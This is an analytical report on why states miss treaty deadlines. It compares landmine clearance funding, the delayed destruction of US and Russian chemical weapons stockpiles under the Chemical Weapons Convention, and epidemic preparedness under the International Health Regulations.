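International funding fell by $37.3 million, or 5 per cent, in 2024, which is too small a change to support strong conclusions. The recorded American contribution dropped by $111.6 million, but the United States did not supply its usual data, so the campaign compiled a figure from public databases that may be incomplete. Japan's contribution was $37.4 million for the calendar year, but in its own treaty report Japan reported $72.1 million for the fiscal year from April 2024. The $34.7 million difference is almost as large as the whole fall in international funding.

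The rise in the overall total is no more reliable. Azerbaijan's reported state spending on mine action rose by about $50 million, from $64.8 million in 2023 to $114.6 million in 2024. That is more than the increase in the world total, and Azerbaijan has no clearance deadline because it does not belong to the Mine Ban Treaty. Germany accounted for another $27.1 million of national spending, which went to clearing cluster munitions from a former military training area at Wittstock. National spending is also badly under-reported. Only six of the 32 states with clearance deadlines gave a figure in their treaty reports for 2024.

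The amount recorded for clearance also rose, from $401.8 million in 2023 to $571.3 million in 2024. Most of the increase was probably a change in bookkeeping, because money donors did not assign to any one activity fell by slightly more over the same period.

The National reports, from the 2026 edition of the Monitor, that funding was stable in 2025 but looks less secure from here on.

### A small group of donors

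The five largest donors gave 62 per cent of international funding in 2024: the United States ($198.1 million), Germany ($100.4 million), the European Union ($67 million), Norway ($57.9 million) and Switzerland ($45.3 million). The top five's share had been between 70 and 77 per cent in each of the previous five years, and it fell mainly because the United States gave less. All the other donors together gave 15 per cent more than in 2023, and about half of that increase came from Saudi Arabia. The top five's share was again 62 per cent in 2025.

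Over the five years to 2024, the United States provided 35 per cent of international funding for mine clearance, although it has never joined the treaty. Mine clearance may have to compete with more urgent causes within a donor's budget. Germany, for example, funds it from the foreign ministry's humanitarian budget, which also has to cover food and shelter for people in the latest emergency, according to D+C, a German magazine on development policy.

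The government with the legal duty to clear the land usually doesn't control the international funding for clearance. In 2024, international non-governmental organisations such as the HALO Trust and MAG received 67 per cent of this funding, while national institutions such as mine action authorities received 5 per cent. A state can therefore miss its deadline because a foreign donor has ended a contract with one of these organisations.

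### Where the money moved

International funding was almost the same in 2023 as in 2022, but Ukraine's share of it rose from 20 to 39 per cent. Funding for everything else fell by 23 per cent, from about $639 million to $490 million. In 2024 Ukraine received $252.4 million, or 33 per cent of the total, and the rest of the world received $509 million. After adjusting for inflation, the rest of the world received at least 37 per cent less in 2024 than in 2017.

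A comparison of two five-year periods shows which countries gained and lost. The figures are in millions of dollars, before inflation:

| Recipient | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 62.9 | 758.5 | +1,106% |
| Yemen | 44.6 | 155.4 | +248% |
| Cambodia | 117.0 | 162.1 | +39% |
| Colombia | 176.7 | 159.8 | −10% |
| Iraq | 548.0 | 418.5 | −24% |
| Syria | 232.6 | 143.3 | −38% |
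| Laos | 403.1 | 233.8 | −42% |
| Afghanistan | 500.3 | 211.9 | −58% |

Ukraine gained $696 million between the two periods, while the five countries in this table whose funding fell lost a combined $693 million. The timing only partly supports the idea that donors moved money from those countries to Ukraine. Iraq's funding has been falling since 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Afghanistan has struggled to attract money since the Taliban took power in August 2021. Some of the money for Ukraine also came from donors that were increasing their budgets. Denmark more than doubled its giving in 2024 and spent 76 per cent of it in Ukraine.

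Ukraine's share fell again in 2025, to 28 per cent, but Iraq, Afghanistan and Colombia still lost money. If "stable" means that total funding was close to its 2024 level, Ukraine received about $40 million less than the year before, so an increase in Ukraine's funding would not explain the latest losses elsewhere. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which a few countries at war receive a growing share of the money and other heavily mined countries receive much less. Yemen, whose funding tripled in 2024, also fits this pattern. Saudi Arabia, which has fought in the war there, supplied 84 per cent of Yemen's funding that year.

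James Cowan, the head of the HALO Trust, warned against "funding cuts or declining international attention", according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The figures suggest that donors have kept funding work on landmines overall, but that their attention to each country fades as newer wars begin. This differs from the cycle that Downs described, and it puts a state that stopped fighting twenty years ago at a disadvantage.

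African states receive particularly little funding. No country south of the Sahara was among the ten largest recipients between 2020 and 2024. Over those five years, Chad received $2.1 million, Mauritania $2.5 million and Niger $1.3 million, although Chad and Mauritania both have large mined areas.

Funding was uneven among states with little land left to clear. Seven states with less than five square kilometres left received a combined $55.2 million for clearance in 2024, nearly twice as much as five states with between 20 and 99 square kilometres each. But Ecuador, Niger and Peru, which also still had deadlines to meet, do not appear on the list of recipients. Neither does Guinea-Bissau, though it may have received something through a Dutch programme in 16 countries, for which the Netherlands did not provide a complete breakdown.

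### The American aid freeze of 2025

On 20 January 2025 the White House ordered a review of American foreign aid, and within two weeks newspapers reported that demining work had stopped around the world. The United States then ended some programmes and left others suspended. According to D+C, it later approved funding again for some of the suspended programmes.

By December, programmes had ended in Afghanistan, Iraq, Yemen, Colombia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe, according to Ruth Bottomley, who researches funding for the Monitor (Le Poidevin, *Landmine casualties hit 4-year high, driven by conflicts in Syria, Myanmar*, Reuters, 2025). UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, says non-governmental organisations have closed programmes and dismissed thousands of staff, most of them citizens of the affected countries.

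Afghanistan had lost about three-quarters of its mine action funding before the freeze began. It received an average of $100 million a year between 2015 and 2019. This was down to about $66 million by 2022, and fell by 60 per cent to $26.6 million in 2023. Funding was almost the same in 2024, when the United States was still paying the HALO Trust to clear and destroy stockpiles of weapons in the country. The freeze then ended some of the remaining programmes, and total funding fell again in 2025. The Afghan authorities reported spending only about $40,000 of their own money on mine action in 2024, so they could hardly have taken over the wages.

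At a UN event in December 2025, mine action workers said that shrinking resources had left civilians in Afghanistan and Nigeria exposed to unexploded weapons, according to UN News' *UN sounds alarm as landmine deaths rise amid funding cuts* (2025). Afghanistan had almost 500 casualties that year, more than any other state party. It also had many casualties when it was better funded, so this figure doesn't prove that the cuts caused them.

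Programmes collapsed in a year of stable overall funding because a new grant in one country cannot keep a team employed in another. Even a temporary suspension does lasting damage if a charity has no reserves. The charity has to let trained deminers go, and when the money returns it must find and train replacements before clearance can resume.

The freeze may also take time to affect total funding. Bottomley thought it likely that funding for every affected state could decline in 2026. The campaign had already warned that other large donors were considering cuts as their interest in defence spending grew.

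### The UN's own fund

The UN Voluntary Trust Fund for Assistance in Mine Action, which UNMAS runs, has shrunk much more than mine action funding as a whole. Contributions fell from $125 million to $46 million over the seven years to 2025, according to a 2026 report by Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, cited in Arab News' *At least 58 states, territories contaminated by mines*. The drop is 63 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

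UNMAS gives the same two figures, but they are hard to reconcile with the campaign's figure of only $28.2 million for UNMAS in 2024, which includes some money from other UN funds. The two organizations may count contributions differently, so the size of the change is less certain than its direction.

Total international funding was higher in 2024 than in 2018, so the UN fund's decline reflects a change in how donors give more than in how much they give. A donor that pays a charity directly can choose the country and the work, and can show its voters what the money bought. The fund still suits donors that give too little to run their own programmes. Andorra, Estonia, Liechtenstein and Poland all used it in 2024 for contributions of less than $1 million.

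### Is money the real reason for delay?

A funding shortfall can force a state to request an extension even if its crews work as fast as planned. Suppose a state has 50 square kilometres to clear at $1.5 million each and expects $15 million a year, so it plans to finish in five years. If donors give only $10 million a year, a third of the land will still be mined at the deadline, and the state will have to apply for more time.

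Angola comes close to this case. It received $9.8 million in 2024 and released 5.55 square kilometres, at about $1.8 million per square kilometre. Croatia's whole budget that year was about $72 million, and its cost per square kilometre was about $1.4 million. These costs per square kilometre are crude, because the money also pays for other activities and some land needs only a survey, but they suggest that Angola was getting reasonable value from far less money. Angola has between 20 and 99 square kilometres left, which would take four to 18 years at its 2024 pace, and it has asked for five years.

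Even so, falling funding does not fully explain Angola's slow progress. Its international funding fell by less than 20 per cent in 2024, while the area of land it released fell by almost half. Angola had also been falling short of its plan for years when it applied for an extension, two months after the American freeze began. The freeze therefore did not cause Angola to miss its old deadline, though it may make the new one harder to meet.

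Colombia has a weaker case that it was short of money before 2025. It received $30.8 million from abroad in 2024, among the largest amounts in the world, for less than five square kilometres of known mined land. Its five-year total had fallen by only a tenth. Something else must have delayed the work, perhaps missing surveys or poor access to the land. Since then Colombia has lost American programmes, and because it reported only $1.6 million of national spending, it is very vulnerable to further cuts. Lack of money may therefore explain its next extension request much better than it explains the one it made in 2025.

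The Democratic Republic of the Congo cited falling donor money in its request. In 2024 it had $3.7 million for mine action, including its own contribution, and less than half a square kilometre left to clear. At Croatia's cost per square kilometre, the remaining work would cost about $0.7 million. Even if it cost ten times as much because the sites are remote or dangerous, two years of funding at the 2024 level would cover it. Some of the $3.7 million may have been earmarked for other purposes, and a government cannot always move such money to its last minefields. In that case, the problem is how the money is allocated, and a larger total would not necessarily solve it.

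Cambodia's government had said it would spend $30 million on clearance in 2023 and similar amounts in each of the next two years. It provided $30.4 million in 2023 but only $2 million in 2024, when the area released fell by more than two-thirds. The $28 million drop was almost as much as Cambodia received from all its foreign donors in 2024. It seems at least as likely a cause of the decline in area released as the newly discovered minefields that the campaign blames.

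A working group of states parties, led by Norway, has studied the causes of delay. UNMAS's *Statement under agenda item 7* (2026) summarises its findings that funding is crucial, but that missing surveys, too few people to carry them out, outdated national standards and short-term grants also hold states back. Some of these problems are partly financial, since surveys cost money and a programme that relies on one-year grants will struggle to keep skilled staff. The Monitor still rated Afghanistan as on target in October 2025, after its funding had collapsed, but that rating was based on the country's pace in 2024, before the American cuts.

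A lack of money holds back some late states, but for others it is partly an acceptable excuse. Citing it places the responsibility on donors and spares the government from admitting that it has neglected the task. Other states can't easily check this claim as long as requests leave out how much funding is already in hand. A good test would be whether the state has spent what it promised from its own budget, though this would be unfair to the poorest states.

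### A proposed fund for clearance deadlines

In October 2024, MAG's *A Voluntary Multi-Donor Fund for Sustainable APMBC Completion* proposed a fund for states that were close to finishing clearance but could not attract donors. The fund would be tied to the clearance duty in Article 5 and rely on the plans in states' extension requests. The following month, the states parties adopted a five-year action plan that commits them to "explore the feasibility" of such a fund and decide on it by their 23rd annual meeting. According to the VTF Working Group's *Explore the feasibility of establishing a voluntary trust fund*, Algeria, Colombia, the Netherlands and Switzerland joined Norway in the group, with Japan and Zambia as observers.

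Norway argues that the fund could help states that are making good progress but are short of money. The ICBL (2025), which publishes the Monitor, expects the fund to help states finish clearance sooner and to make the treaty more credible. Mine Action Review (2025) supports it because of the American cuts and possible cuts by other traditional donors.

A pooled fund could give Chad, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Niger $5 million each a year for a total of $20 million, less than 3 per cent of international funding in 2024. It could also keep paying for work in a country after the country is no longer in the news, which individual donors have been reluctant to do.

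If donors have been withdrawing from the UN's existing voluntary fund because they prefer to choose which country gets their money, the proposed fund may have the same problem. It might also attract only money that donors would have given to mine clearance anyway, and some of that would go to running another secretariat. UNMAS has suggested limiting that cost by creating a dedicated "window" inside the UN fund, but it manages that fund and so has an interest in the outcome.

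A special fund could also make governments less willing to pay for clearing their last minefields, because they would expect the fund to pay. The fund could guard against this by asking each applicant to contribute in proportion to its means.

Mine action funding had a record year, but much of the total was Azerbaijan's spending on its own land. The United Kingdom's *Statement* (2025) to the December 2025 meeting acknowledged the record but rightly qualified it. Donors could still cite the record to argue that mine action has little need for a new appeal.

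When UNMAS spoke on 17 June 2026, the states parties had not decided whether to create the fund, and several options for running it remained open. They had to decide by their annual meeting, due at the end of that November.

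## Destroying declared chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997 and has 193 member states, requires its members to destroy any chemical weapons they own. It gave owners ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, whereas states clearing mines can ask for extensions without limit. The United States and Russia, which together declared almost all of the world's known stockpile, took the full extension and still missed the final date. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023.

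### The timetable

The detailed rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* are strictest for Category 1, which covers the most dangerous weapons, including nerve and mustard agents. States had to destroy 1 per cent of these within three years of the convention's entry into force, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and all of them within ten, by 29 April 2007. They had to destroy empty munitions and weapons containing less dangerous chemicals within five years.

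These interim targets let other governments see well before 2007 if an owner was falling behind. A state could ask for more time to meet one target, but it still had to meet the next one in full, and the final deadline did not change. The annex also bans the cheap methods of disposal (dumping at sea, burial and burning in open pits), so an owner needed a purpose-built plant before it could destroy anything.

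A state that expected to miss the 2007 deadline had to apply for an extension by April 2006, giving its reasons and a detailed plan. The Conference of the States Parties, the members' annual meeting, decided whether to grant it. Any extension had to be as short as possible and could not run past 29 April 2012. The state had to report its progress every 90 days until it finished destroying its weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, sent inspectors to the plants to verify the destruction. In December 2006 the conference extended the deadlines for the United States and Russia to the 2012 limit.

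### American plans from 1985 to 2023

The American programme is older than the convention. In 1985 Congress ordered the Department of Defense to destroy the country's stockpile, which was held at eight army depots on the mainland and on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tracked the estimates as they grew. The table draws on three GAO reports, *Chemical Weapons* (1991), *Chemical Weapons* (2003) and *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007). The final cost is from Task & Purpose, an American military news site, which credits the New York Times.

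| Date of estimate | Total cost | Expected finish |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 |
| 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 |
| 1998 | $15 billion | November 2005 |
| 2001 | $24 billion | May 2011 |
| 2005 | $32 billion | June 2017 |
| Outcome | $42 billion | July 2023 |

The expected dates from 1998 onwards do not cover two depots, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, which Congress had moved into a separate programme. The final cost was nearly 25 times the first estimate, while American consumer prices less than tripled.

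The United States took a little over 26 years from the convention's entry into force to destroy its declared chemical weapons, for a slippage ratio of 2.6. But its programme was already behind schedule by 1997. Under the 1985 law, the work should have taken about nine years, and it took almost 38, a ratio of 4.2.

### Why the Americans were late

The Army planned to take the weapons apart by machine and burn the contents at very high temperatures. It built the first plant on Johnston Atoll to test the process. Between July 1990 and February 1991, the plant's best monthly average was 13 rockets an hour, against a goal of 24. Conveyor belts, bolts and sliding gates caused problems. The plant then shut for six months while the Army investigated possible construction defects. Congress had forbidden tests at the mainland plants until the Army had analysed the results from Johnston, so problems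 there also delayed the other sites. Even so, the 1991 schedule assumed that the plants would work almost twice as fast as Johnston had. When the Department of Defense revised its plans in 2001, it found that the old dates had been based largely on overly optimistic engineering estimates.

Many people who lived near the depots did not want an incinerator. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) listed public concern about the safety of incineration among the main reasons for rising costs and delay, along with environmental law and the introduction of other technologies. The same testimony gave the Army's cost estimate as nearly $25 billion, well above the figure for 1998, so the estimates may not all have covered the same work.

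Some of the concern was reasonable. At Tooele in Utah, the largest site, a worker came into contact with nerve agent in July 2002, and investigators found that safety procedures were inadequate or that staff had not followed them. Tooele stopped destroying weapons for eight months. State regulators closed the plant at Umatilla in Oregon that October, when its furnaces gave off more heavy metals than expected during testing. At Anniston in Alabama, officials argued with the Army over how to protect nearby schools and residents with special needs if an accident happened.

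The Anniston dispute also led to an expensive delay elsewhere over a small budget shortfall. The department agreed to spend another $40.5 million on protective equipment for the community but had not budgeted for it. It took $14.9 million of this from the plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, whose construction and testing then fell a year behind schedule. Officials expected the delay to cost $90 million.

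Management problems made the delays worse. Responsibility for the programme moved between the Army and the Department of Defense three times in two decades, and the programme had no manager for most of a year from April 2002. Contractors also had little financial reason to hurry. From 2003 to 2006 the Army paid them $94 million of a possible $112 million in performance awards, mostly for safety, environmental compliance and management, while the schedule slipped.

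The interim targets gave little warning of these problems. The United States reached the 1 per cent target more than two years early and the 20 per cent target nine months early. These targets were easy because it had been destroying weapons since 1990 and needed only two working plants to meet them. By March 2004, however, a month before 45 per cent was due, progress had slowed and it had destroyed just over 27 per cent, according to GAO's 2004 testimony *Chemical Weapons*.

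In April 2006 the department announced that it would miss the 2012 deadline too and would have destroyed only 66 per cent of its stockpile by then. In April 2007 programme officials put the chance of meeting the deadline at 5 per cent for Anniston, 2 per cent for Umatilla and 1 per cent for Tooele. The 66 per cent forecast was too pessimistic, as 90 per cent had been destroyed by the end of 2011, according to the OPCW. The remaining tenth was at Pueblo and Blue Grass, where destruction had not yet started, so the other seven sites, including these three, must have been finished or nearly finished.

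### The last tenth

The slippage ratio was about 1.5 for the first 90 per cent of the American stockpile. The last 10 per cent raised it to 2.6, and most of the added delay came from a decision not to burn the weapons.

In 1996 Congress and the president responded to public concern by setting up a programme to find alternatives to incineration. According to the Department of Defense's *Selected Acquisition Report* (2022), the department directed the programme to develop neutralisation, which breaks the agent down chemically, for Pueblo in July 2002 and for Blue Grass in February 2003. Pueblo destroyed its first weapons in March 2015 and Blue Grass in June 2019. Costs rose so far that the programme had to report a breach of federal limits in 2006, 2010 and 2017.

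*U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* (Rozei, 2023) reports a different view from Craig Williams, who headed the citizens' commission at Blue Grass. He said the main challenge was persuading the military to give up incineration, which it had chosen "with no public input". The delay might have been much shorter if the Army had consulted the neighbours before choosing a method. Incineration was also slow, as Johnston showed, but the plants that used it finished more than a decade before Blue Grass.

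### Russia and the Global Partnership

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, the largest stockpile in the world, and had very little money to destroy it. It missed both the 1 per cent and the 20 per cent targets. In 2001, before it had destroyed anything, it asked for five more years. Destruction began in December 2002 and reached 1 per cent the following April. Russia finished in September 2017, a little over 20 years after the convention entered into force, which gives a ratio of 2.0.

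Russia's programme depended at first on foreign governments. Germany helped to build the first plant, at Gorny, and the United States agreed to pay for a much larger one at Shchuch'ye, near the Kazakh border. But the US Congress refused to fund construction at Shchuch'ye in the fiscal years 2000 and 2001. In May 2006 the GAO was still asking for more reliable data on the plant's cost and schedule, according to an audit title in LegiStorm's *Chemical weapons* list.

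In June 2002, nine months after the attacks of 11 September, the leaders of the G8 (seven rich democracies and Russia) launched the Global Partnership against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction. They pledged up to $20 billion over ten years, half of it from the United States, for projects initially in Russia. Each donor chose its own projects. Besides destroying chemical weapons, the money was meant for dismantling old nuclear submarines, disposing of surplus plutonium and uranium, and employing former weapons scientists.

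Only a small part of the $20 billion went to destroying chemical weapons, so a Russian official who planned around the full sum would have been badly misled. The largest foreign project of this kind, the American plant at Shchuch'ye, cost about $1 billion, and some of that money came from an older American programme. Germany, Britain, Canada, Italy and others paid for smaller projects.

Foreign money seems to have mattered more for starting the destruction than for finishing it. Russia destroyed 60 per cent of its stockpile in the nine years to the end of 2011, or just under 7 per cent a year. The ten-year pledge ended in 2012, yet Russia destroyed the other 40 per cent in less than six years, at about 7 per cent a year. By then the plants existed and Russia was far richer than in the 1990s.

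### What the members did in 2011

By late 2011 the United States, Russia and Libya had notified the OPCW that they would miss the final deadline of 29 April 2012. Libya, which had joined the convention later and had just been through a civil war, had destroyed 54 per cent. The convention permitted no further extension, so its members had to decide how to respond when two of the most powerful among them missed the deadline.

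Their answer, adopted on 1 December, was OPCW's *Final Extended Deadline of 29 April 2012* (2011). It required the three states to finish in "the shortest time possible" at their own expense, and it added these duties:

- **A plan.** Each state had to name a planned completion date and set out, plant by plant and year by year, what it would destroy.
- **Reports.** Each state had to report on progress and brief members behind closed doors at every regular session of the Executive Council, a smaller group of members that meets several times a year. The OPCW's director-general had to report separately, using what inspectors had seen for themselves.
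- **Reviews.** The full conference had to examine progress every year, and the less frequent review conferences had to do so in more depth.
- **Visits.** A delegation from the council had to visit the United States and Russia in alternate years, and Libya every two years. It was to see the plants and meet officials and, if possible, members of parliament.

In the decision, the members imposed no penalty, set no new legal deadline, and did not find that anyone had broken the convention. They noted that the three states would be late for reasons "unrelated to the commitment" they had made to destroy their weapons. The director-general had told them much the same, adding that the convention's negotiators had not anticipated these reasons.

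Members usually decide by consensus, but Iran insisted on a vote and lost by 101 to 1. It argued that a state that missed the final deadline was non-compliant and that the conference should say so. Iran had a quarrel with the United States, but Iraqi gas attacks had also killed thousands of Iranians in the 1980s. Iran had a good legal case, because under the text the deadline may "in no case" go beyond 15 years.

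### Leniency or effective pressure?

The decision was lenient, because the members accepted the excuse five months before the deadline passed and let each late state choose its own date. A state that chooses its own date can choose an easy one, which is the objection that Downs and colleagues raise against treaties with good compliance records. States could also change their dates later. Russia first promised to finish in December 2015, then moved the date to 2020, and finished between the two.

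A penalty would probably have achieved little, though. The conference can suspend a member's rights and refer grave cases to the United Nations, but the United States and Russia can each veto action in the Security Council. A penalty also would not have made the plants run faster. At Pueblo, Colorado's regulators first limited new detonation chambers to half the rate they had shown in tests, and later to three-quarters. If the federal government had overridden such limits to satisfy a treaty, it would have confirmed the neighbours' fears.

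Most governments attribute the overruns to technical and economic problems, according to CBW Events, a project that records developments in chemical and biological weapons. The American case supports this explanation. A country that wanted to keep its weapons would not have spent $42 billion destroying them, or destroyed 90 per cent of them before the members adopted any special measures. But the United States had the means to finish, which a poor country might not. It chose a slower method for the last two depots because residents would not accept the faster one. Neither side of the compliance debate has much to say about a capable state that is late because its own voters objected.

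Some evidence suggests that the treaty deadlines sped up destruction even without a penalty for missing them. Before 2012, Congress authorised bonuses of up to $165 million at each incineration site for finishing by the treaty deadline or close to it. The bonuses cannot fully explain the faster pace, because Umatilla finished destroying its sarin rockets in August 2006, a year ahead of schedule and before the bonuses existed.

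The later date, 30 September 2023, was also demanding. At the end of 2022 Blue Grass had destroyed about a third of the last type of rocket it had left. It needed to average 124 a day to finish on time and was destroying 132. The department was preparing a second way to process the most corroded rockets, and contractors could earn up to $110 million for finishing sooner and more cheaply. They destroyed the last rocket on 7 July 2023.

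The reports and visits may have helped to keep officials working to that date, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the bonuses, or from American officials' wish to stop Russia, Syria and Iran from calling them hypocrites. The decision's clearest success was that all three states it covered stayed in the convention and under inspection while they finished the work. It worked on states that were already far along in destroying their weapons, and would probably have had much less effect on a state that had decided to keep them.

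The United States received one five-year extension, not two as Rozei writes. From 2012 to 2023, it was past its deadline and under supervision.

### Weapons outside the declared stockpiles

After the United States destroyed its last chemical rocket, OPCW (2023) announced that it had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared. It could not verify the destruction of any weapons that states had hidden. Many governments accuse Russia and Syria of keeping secret stocks, and OPCW investigators concluded that Syria used chemical weapons several times between 2013 and 2018.

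The announcement also left out weapons that armies had abandoned abroad. The largest group is in China, where Japanese forces left hundreds of thousands of chemical shells at the end of the Second World War. Under the convention, Japan must pay for their destruction and supply the experts and equipment. The first deadline was April 2007, the same as for the stockpiles, and the members extended it to April 2012. Japan and China then aimed to finish work at the largest burial site, Haerbaling in Jilin province, by 2022, but the target is now 2027.

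If Japan meets it at the end of that year, the ratio will be 3.1, the same as for Cambodia's minefields. As in mine clearance, crews have to find the weapons first, and in China they must also identify what is in each shell before destroying it.

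## Epidemic preparedness under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations of 2005 require states to be able to detect a dangerous outbreak early, report it and contain it. They came into force in June 2007 and gave states five years to build the necessary services. Only 42 of 193 states reported meeting the June 2012 deadline. Most of the others obtained two more years, and many then asked for another two.

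A laboratory needs staff and supplies every year, whereas a cleared minefield stays clear unless someone lays new mines. A laboratory's successes are also hard to see. If a nurse reports an unusual cluster of fevers and a laboratory identifies the virus in time to isolate the patients, there is no epidemic for the news to cover or for legislators to discuss in a budget debate. Interest in preparedness tends to peak after an outbreak that nobody stopped in time.

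### What states had to build

The regulations call the required services *core capacities*. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* groups them under eight headings: legislation and financing, coordination, surveillance, response, preparedness, risk communication, human resources, and laboratories. States also had to prepare their main airports, ports, and land crossings, and to plan for chemical and radiation hazards as well as infections.

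The regulations describe what these services must be able to do, so the World Health Organization (WHO) had to define what would count as having them. *Is countries' transparency associated with gaps between countries' self and external evaluations* (Tsai and Turbat, 2020) dates WHO's monitoring questionnaire to 2010, about three years into the five-year period, so a health ministry that waited for the detailed standard had about two years to meet it.

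At a WHO board meeting before the deadline, Estonia predicted on behalf of the European Union that many countries would miss it, and India asked for more time, according to People's Health Movement's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)*.

### Two extensions, then no date

A state could extend its deadline to June 2014. A second extension, to June 2016, required "exceptional circumstances" and a new plan, and WHO's director-general decided on each request after hearing from a committee of experts. The committee's report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015), gives the position at two dates:

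| Date | Said they met the standard | Asked for more time | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 42 | 118 | 33 |
| November 2014 | 64 | 81 | 48 |

The committee met for two days in November 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. States had attributed their delays to decades of conflict, natural disasters, staff shortages and vaccination campaigns that competed for the same resources. Most of these would count as problems of capacity in Chayes and Chayes's account. The committee advised the director-general to grant every extension request, including any that arrived later, whether or not the state had sent an adequate plan. It also complained that countries were concentrating on extending deadlines rather than expanding their capacities, although its advice gave them little reason to change this.

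A state that finished in June 2016 would have a slippage ratio of 1.8, which is lower than for any of the late mine clearances described earlier. This comparison makes compliance with the health regulations look better than it was, because many states had still not finished when the last extension ended, as *Main challenges of the detection in the context of global health security* notes. The regulations offered them no third extension, and the committee had advised treating the work as a continuing process, so there is no newly promised date from which to calculate their ratio. A state that still fell short in November 2026 would already have taken 3.9 times as long as the regulations first allowed.

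### What outside experts found

The figure of 64 states comes from governments' own reports to WHO. *Toward a Common Secure Future* warns that even this low number may be too high, because self-assessments are unreliable when nobody checks them.

In February 2016, after the Ebola epidemic, WHO and its partners adopted the Joint External Evaluation to check countries' epidemic preparedness. A country first scores itself, then a team of outside experts visits and gives its own scores from 1 to 5. The evaluation is voluntary, and 52 countries had completed one by mid-July 2017, according to *US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Its Partners’ Contributions*.

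Tsai and Turbat divided the self-reported percentages by 20 to put them on the same five-point scale as the experts' scores, and found that the experts' scores were typically 1 to 1.5 points lower. The averages below cover 127 countries that reported on themselves in 2016 and 74 that had an external evaluation, so the two sets are only roughly comparable.

| Capacity | Self-reported, out of 5 | External, out of 5 |
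|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Laboratories | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Response | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Human resources | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Response, the ability to act once someone has found an outbreak, shows the widest gap of the four.

Tsai and Turbat tested whether governments were exaggerating. They reasoned that if so, countries with strong civil liberties should have smaller gaps, because journalists and citizens could challenge false claims. Instead, the more developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap, and civil liberties made no clear difference once the analysis adjusted for development. Tsai and Turbat concluded that the gaps arose mainly because richer countries interpreted the questions differently.

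The scales may explain some of this result. The external scale starts at 1, so a country that gives itself 20 per cent, or 1 out of 5, cannot receive a lower score from the experts, while a country that claims 95 per cent can receive a much lower one. The result is therefore not good evidence that poor governments report more honestly. Self-reported scores fell on every item between 2016 and 2017, perhaps because governments now expected someone to check them.

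Average scores can also change because a different set of countries reports. In WHO's Western Pacific region, the average self-reported score fell from 72 per cent in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2023, according to *Progress on International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities*. But the number of states reporting rose from 19 to 26, and the additional states included Kiribati, which gave itself 40 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for Japan.

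The scores seem to measure something useful. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research finding that, between 2010 and 2016, capacity scores 10 per cent higher were associated with 14 to 20 per cent fewer cross-border disease events. This is a correlation, and countries with better scores may differ in other ways. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* reports that some researchers found no link between traditional measures of preparedness and how well countries fared against COVID-19. A country that is good at catching small outbreaks may still handle a pandemic badly.

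### Panic and neglect

Governments usually spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest soon afterwards, much as Anthony Downs's attention cycle would predict. Public health specialists call this pattern "panic and neglect." An early example followed the swine flu pandemic. In 2011, a WHO committee recommended a contingency fund for health emergencies and a reserve of health workers who could travel to an outbreak. By November 2014, the only result was an emergency fund for Africa. With Ebola spreading, a new committee repeated both recommendations.

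Preparedness funding is hard to trace because donors rarely record it as a separate item. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* searched aid databases in nine languages for phrases such as "pandemic planning" and "outbreak response". The paper counted preparedness separately from the COVID-19 response and noted that very little was known about global spending on either.

Total health aid is easier to follow, though it also pays for work such as treating HIV and malaria. *Health sector spending and spending on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, and malaria* puts it at $40.6 billion in 2019. EATG's *Funding for lifesaving global health programs forecasted to reach 15-year low* gives later estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, of a record $80 billion in 2021 and $39 billion in 2025, with a forecast of $36 billion by 2030. Because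 the 2019 figure comes from an earlier study, the small difference between 2019 and 2025 means little. Still, health aid had clearly lost its pandemic gains by 2025.

Part of the fall was reasonable, because much of the money in 2021 went to fighting COVID-19 and donors could stop buying emergency supplies when the emergency ended. Health aid dropped by 21 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Think Global Health's *The State of Global Health Funding* (2025), which implies a total of just under $50 billion in 2024. About three-quarters of the decline from the peak had therefore happened before the cuts of 2025. The decline would be a case of panic and neglect if donors failed to pay for the permanent laboratories and surveillance that should catch the next outbreak.

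Donors have given far less for epidemic preparedness than expert panels recommended. A panel for the G20 group of large economies called for an additional $15 billion a year in aid over five years, on top of extra domestic health spending worth 1 per cent of each country's GDP. A WHO-convened panel proposed an additional $10 billion. The main new institution is the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank since 2022, which gives poorer countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. In 2024 it asked donors for $2 billion over three years, and its pledging event that October raised about half. Even the full amount would have covered less than 5 per cent of the additional aid the G20 panel recommended for each year.

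### Fading attention or a general cut in aid?

Fading interest in epidemics does not explain the cuts of 2025 and 2026 well. If it did, we would expect preparedness to lose more than other kinds of aid, and money to return when a new outbreak makes the news.

The United States accounts for most of the fall in health aid in 2025. It had supplied around 35 per cent of the total for a decade, but cut its contribution by 67 per cent, or more than $9 billion, as the total fell by roughly $10 billion. The cut followed the American aid freeze, which also stopped demining and had little to do with interest in epidemics. Britain reduced its health aid by 39 per cent, France by 33 per cent and Germany by 12 per cent, according to Fair Observer's *Rebalancing Power in Global Health*. Britain and Germany were moving money to defence, according to Newswav's *Countries slash global health aid for poorer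 countries to lowest level* (2025).

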